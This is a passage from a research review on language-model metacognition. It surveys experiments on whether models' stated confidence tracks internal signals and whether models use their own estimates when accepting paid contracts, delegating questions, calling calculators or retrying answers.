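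Training experiments offer only indirect evidence that stated confidence follows the internal signal, because training can teach a model to report a signal that it did not report before. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) interprets its gains as a better late-stage translation of an existing signal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) teaches reasoning models to state a probe's score.

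The most direct test would be to change the component that a correctness probe reads and then measure the stated confidence. None of the steering experiments did this. They changed states that the researchers had selected by confidence, answer probability or the effect of replacing a wrong answer. The second condition for stated confidence to follow the internal signal therefore remains untested.

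List counting would suit a test of whether stated confidence follows the internal signal, because probes often recover the right count when the model's answer is wrong. A researcher could choose lists of a single length that the model sometimes counts correctly, train a probe to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and edit only the component that this probe reads. If the stated confidence rose and fell with the edit, and edits of the same size in random directions had no such effect, the stated confidence would follow the signal. If it didn't change with the edit, the signal would be present but unreported. If no probe could separate right from wrong answers at a fixed length, there would be no evidence of a signal to report, even if another probe recovered the count well.

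## Whether models act on their own estimates

Choices can also show whether a model uses information about its own failures. The model may decline a task, hand a question to someone else, call a calculator or revise its answer, and each of these helps most when it would otherwise fail. Psychologists study animals this way because animals can't describe their confidence. They let an animal skip some trials and check whether it skips the ones it would get wrong. Language models can describe their confidence, but their training text contains so many descriptions of how sure people are that they can produce a plausible rating without drawing on any internal signal. They have less to imitate when they face an unfamiliar choice.

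Whether a model attempts a task also depends on the consequences of attempting or declining it and on the model's habits. A model that never declines may have a good internal estimate of its chance of success but a very low threshold for going ahead. It is therefore more useful to measure whether a model declines the tasks it would fail than how many it declines. In the steering experiments on abstention, internal confidence strongly affected how often a model declined but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

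### Paid work with a penalty for failure

Suppose a task pays 1 for success and costs 1 for failure. With a probability of success p, the expected profit is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so the task is worth taking when p is above 50%. A model that puts its chance at 80% expects to gain 0.6. If its real chance is 40%, it accepts and loses 0.2 on average. The decision follows correctly from the estimate, but the estimate is wrong.

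In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested both models' estimates and their decisions. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, then had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. Reasoning was off so that models could not solve a task before giving their forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Stronger models were not generally better at predicting their success, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose.

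The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row. A contract paid $1 if the model's code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. After each contract it accepted, it learned the result. The model could fulfil half of the contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could fulfil would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

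By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Sonnet had not become better at ranking the contracts, and its stated chances of success fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute the higher profit mainly to Sonnet accepting fewer contracts.

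Accepting fewer contracts at random would not have helped. If a model accepts a share a of the contracts it can fulfil and a share b of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

(a − b) / 2

In an invented example, a model that accepts 98% of the first kind of contract and 90% of the second earns 4 cents per contract. If it raises its threshold so that it accepts 75% and 30%, it earns 22.5 cents, even though it ranks the contracts the same way. Sonnet could already partly distinguish the two kinds, but it profited from this only once it became more selective.

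The contracts came from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore choose well using only a general estimate of each task's difficulty, so the profits don't show that it can identify its own particular weaknesses.

#### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided roughly rationally, given their inflated estimates. Nearly all decisions fitted a threshold: the model accepted when its stated chance was above a certain level and declined when it was below. The researchers fitted a separate threshold for each level of accumulated profit, w, and used these to work out how much the model valued each level, u(w). At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

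p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 70%. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing one dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models showed this caution, which partly offset their overconfidence.

The researchers also required u to rise with profit, as it would for a rational agent. But this requirement is always met, because the equation can be rearranged as

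p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

For any threshold between 0 and 100%, if one step up in profit is worth something, so is every other step. Only the fit to a threshold is a test, and the model wrote its chance of success immediately before its decision, so it may have fit the threshold just by following that number. The results show that decisions agree with stated confidence, but not that the same internal estimate produces both.

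#### Estimates during longer tasks

In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to fix bugs in real software on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. They could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventual success. As they learned more about a task, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

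The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their ranking of the tasks. They then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, which undid the improvement. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off ranked the tasks significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The study's newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now several versions old, so the Claude family may have kept improving on single tasks.

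### Handing a question to a teammate

The contract experiment still has the model rate its confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this with a game in which the model either answers a question or delegates it to a simulated teammate, with the goal of maximising the number of questions the team gets right. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate answered each correctly, so the model can judge the teammate's ability. A separate test beforehand establishes which questions the model gets right by itself. If the model draws on an internal sign of failure, it should delegate the questions it got wrong in that test more often than those it got right.

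A model could also delegate questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore controls for each question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. Where the dataset provides them, he also controls for human difficulty ratings or answer type. For models whose token probabilities are available, he adds the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

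With these controls, many of the 17 models were still more likely to delegate questions they had failed, but the effect was weak: the partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. Few models showed an effect on all four sets of questions. Correctness is a demanding test of whether models act on their own estimates, because a model may be confident and wrong. When Ackerman instead used the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models thus act on their uncertainty more than the results for correctness suggest, but their uncertainty is an imperfect guide to whether their answers are correct.

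Surface features often influenced the decision at least as much, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the team to beat either member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

A model might also delegate in this game without assessing its uncertainty. In the standard version, the model uses its next token either to give an answer or to delegate. If it spreads its probability over several answers, it might delegate simply because no single answer is more probable than delegating. Ackerman removed this possibility for some of the successful models by having them output only the decision whether to answer or delegate, and showing the question again later. The effect shrank but generally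 remained.

#### Multiple-choice and short answers

An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, seemed to show that models need to see the possible answers. Eight of eleven models chose well enough to raise their accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions. Because the two sets differ in subject and format, the researchers made a short-answer version of the science questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones. More models succeeded on the factual questions when given options, and fewer succeeded on the science questions without them.

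Accuracy is a misleading measure here because it also depends on how often a model delegates and whether it repeats its earlier answer. An uncertain model that guesses again has at least a 25% chance of being right when there are four options, but almost none when it has to produce a name or date. The report also measured how well the choice to delegate matched the model's earlier errors. Most models succeeded on this measure in both formats, and the highest correlation was 0.32. In Ackerman's later analysis, which controls for surface features, the difference between formats was not statistically significant (P = 0.08). The format therefore seems to have more effect on how much a model gains from delegating than on whether it can choose the right questions to delegate.

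Ackerman also tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. In this game, the prompt tells the model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it, and asks for a different one. For comparison, another prompt says only that the answer was lost. If n is the share of answers that change after the neutral prompt and c the share that change in the game, the score is

(c − n) / (1 − n)

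A rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, about what the best models scored. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had success on both sets of questions that random choice, implausible answers or added noise could not explain. The models that did best at this were not always those that delegated well, so anticipating an answer and judging how likely it is to be right may be separate skills.

### Calling a calculator

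Arithmetic allows a direct test of self-knowledge by checking whether a model calls a calculator when it would otherwise get the answer wrong. Defining when a model needs the calculator is hard. *When2Tool*, a benchmark from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), grades problems by the size of their numbers, from 235 × 48 to arithmetic with trillions, so a model can choose well by recognising large numbers. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the need separately for each model.

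The researchers used 4,000 problems, ranging from sums such as 21 + 59 to products such as 867 × 671 and chains of up to 39 one-digit numbers. Each model tried every problem ten times without a calculator. If it failed even once, the researchers counted it as needing the calculator for that problem. They then provided a calculator and recorded when the model used it. In a separate run, they asked the model whether it needed a tool, yes or no.

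The last two columns of the table show how closely the calls and the yes-or-no answers correlated with the need, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The call rates and the correlation for calls can be calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Problems that need a calculator | Calls when it needs one | Calls when it doesn't | Correlation, calls | Correlation, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
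| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | −0.07 | 0.23 |

Three of the models called the calculator more often when they needed it than when they didn't, but Llama 3.2 3B did the opposite. Between 26.5% and 54.0% of decisions about whether to call it didn't match the need. Unnecessary calls are weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, since a cautious model might check a sum it would probably get right. Missed calls are stronger evidence, and both Llama models missed about three quarters of the calls they needed.

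The models' calls did not consistently match their needs better than their yes-or-no answers did. Calls were the better match for Llama 3.1 8B, but answers were the better match for Llama 3.2 3B. Asking the yes-or-no question first also changed 18% to 49% of a model's decisions on arithmetic, depending on the model, compared with when it only had to solve the problem.

#### Knowing and doing

Linear probes on the hidden states before the answer predicted the need better than either the calls or the yes-or-no answers did. For most models, the correlation on arithmetic was above 0.4 in many middle and late layers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most mismatches arise because the models have the relevant information but fail to act on it.

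This conclusion depends on treating the probe's output as the model's own knowledge. The problems vary so much in length and kind that a probe could predict many failures from the expression alone. The method also makes failures of knowledge look rare. If a probe is right on 90% of the problems, at most 10% can count as failures of knowledge, whatever information the model itself uses.

Steering the hidden state along the direction that predicts a tool call corrected at least 94.5% of the wrong tool-use decisions on arithmetic in the two models tested, so that direction does affect tool use. The researchers did not steer along the direction that predicts the need for a tool, arguing that this would not be meaningful because no output shows the model's internal assessment. But if steering along that direction changed how often the model called the calculator, this would be evidence that the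 model uses the signal.

They did use the probe to control the calls from outside, forcing a call when the probe predicted a need and blocking it otherwise. On new problems, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen needs the calculator on only 14% of the problems, so never calling it would have achieved most of Qwen's reduction. Never calling it would have left Llama with mismatches on about 41% of the problems, so the probe contributed much more for Llama.

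A call also helps only if the model can use the tool properly. According to *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a calculator corrected ten of a Llama 3.2 model's answers on a set of difficult word problems but turned 219 right answers into wrong ones, so the model was usually better off without it. On the same problems, the newer GPT-5.5 skipped many useful calls and sometimes called the calculator while reporting that it didn't need it.

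Counting would allow a stricter test, because Qwen 2.5-32B's accuracy drops sharply between ten-item and eleven-item lists. A researcher could offer the model a counting tool with a small penalty for each use. If the model used the tool on eleven items but not on ten, a general sense of difficulty could hardly explain the choice.

### Trying again

A model that gives its answer a low chance of being correct could also reason for longer or start again. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chances of being correct before and after attempting 100 problems. Answers with higher ratings were generally more accurate, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when their ratings were low. Anthropic's models often wrote less on problems they rated highly, while several open-weight models wrote more.

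Response length is an ambiguous sign of whether a model acts on its confidence. Hard problems may need more steps, so a model could write more on them without using its confidence rating. A model could also respond to low confidence by checking one step more carefully, which might add little text.

The researchers then built a program that uses both ratings to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try a problem again. For each new attempt, the program gives the model the earlier answers and the reasons for doubt, but not the earlier reasoning. Another run of the model then picks the best attempt. Accuracy on 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. It rose most where the first answer had a low rating, from 16% to 42%. Where the rating was high, accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%.

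More attempts and a good way of choosing among them could produce much of this gain even if the ratings carried no information. In a test on 100 questions, the full program scored 47.0% and random retries scored 45.7% with the same average number of attempts. The 95% intervals (37% to 57% and 43% to 48%) overlap too much to show that the ratings helped. The ratings varied 5.6 times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, so they may help to decide which problems to retry but are of little use for identifying the right attempt.

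#### Which errors can the model fix?

A second attempt is useful only if the model can find a better answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's hidden states distinguish errors it can fix from those it can't. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct and then answered again. It always chose the most probable next token, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

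Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it rejected and about a quarter of the wrong ones it accepted. In both groups, about a third of the changed answers were right. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, which means it made about 15% fewer errors.

Neither Gemma's stated confidence nor the strength of its yes-or-no judgement predicted which changes to its answers would succeed. Combined with the answer's token probabilities, these measures had an AUROC of 0.475, where chance is 0.5. A probe on the hidden state at the line break after the first answer reached 0.614. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.774, against 0.568 for the combined measures. Gemma's hidden state therefore carries a real but weak signal of which changes will succeed, and a program that used it to choose which answers to revise would still make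 many mistakes.

Wrong answers to easy questions might be easier to correct, so the probe could again be detecting difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for difficulty using another probe's estimate of whether the model knows the answer, and the model's state at the line break still added information. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though an inaccurate estimate would weaken the control.

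Patching the line break, as in the experiments on stated confidence, showed that the model's state there also influences whether it accepts its answer. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line-break state in one middle layer recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the information from the line break while leaving the answer intact had no effect, because the answer's last token carries much of the same information. These interventions tested only whether the model accepted or rejected an answer, so they don't show that the signal about which errors it can fix influences whether it revises.
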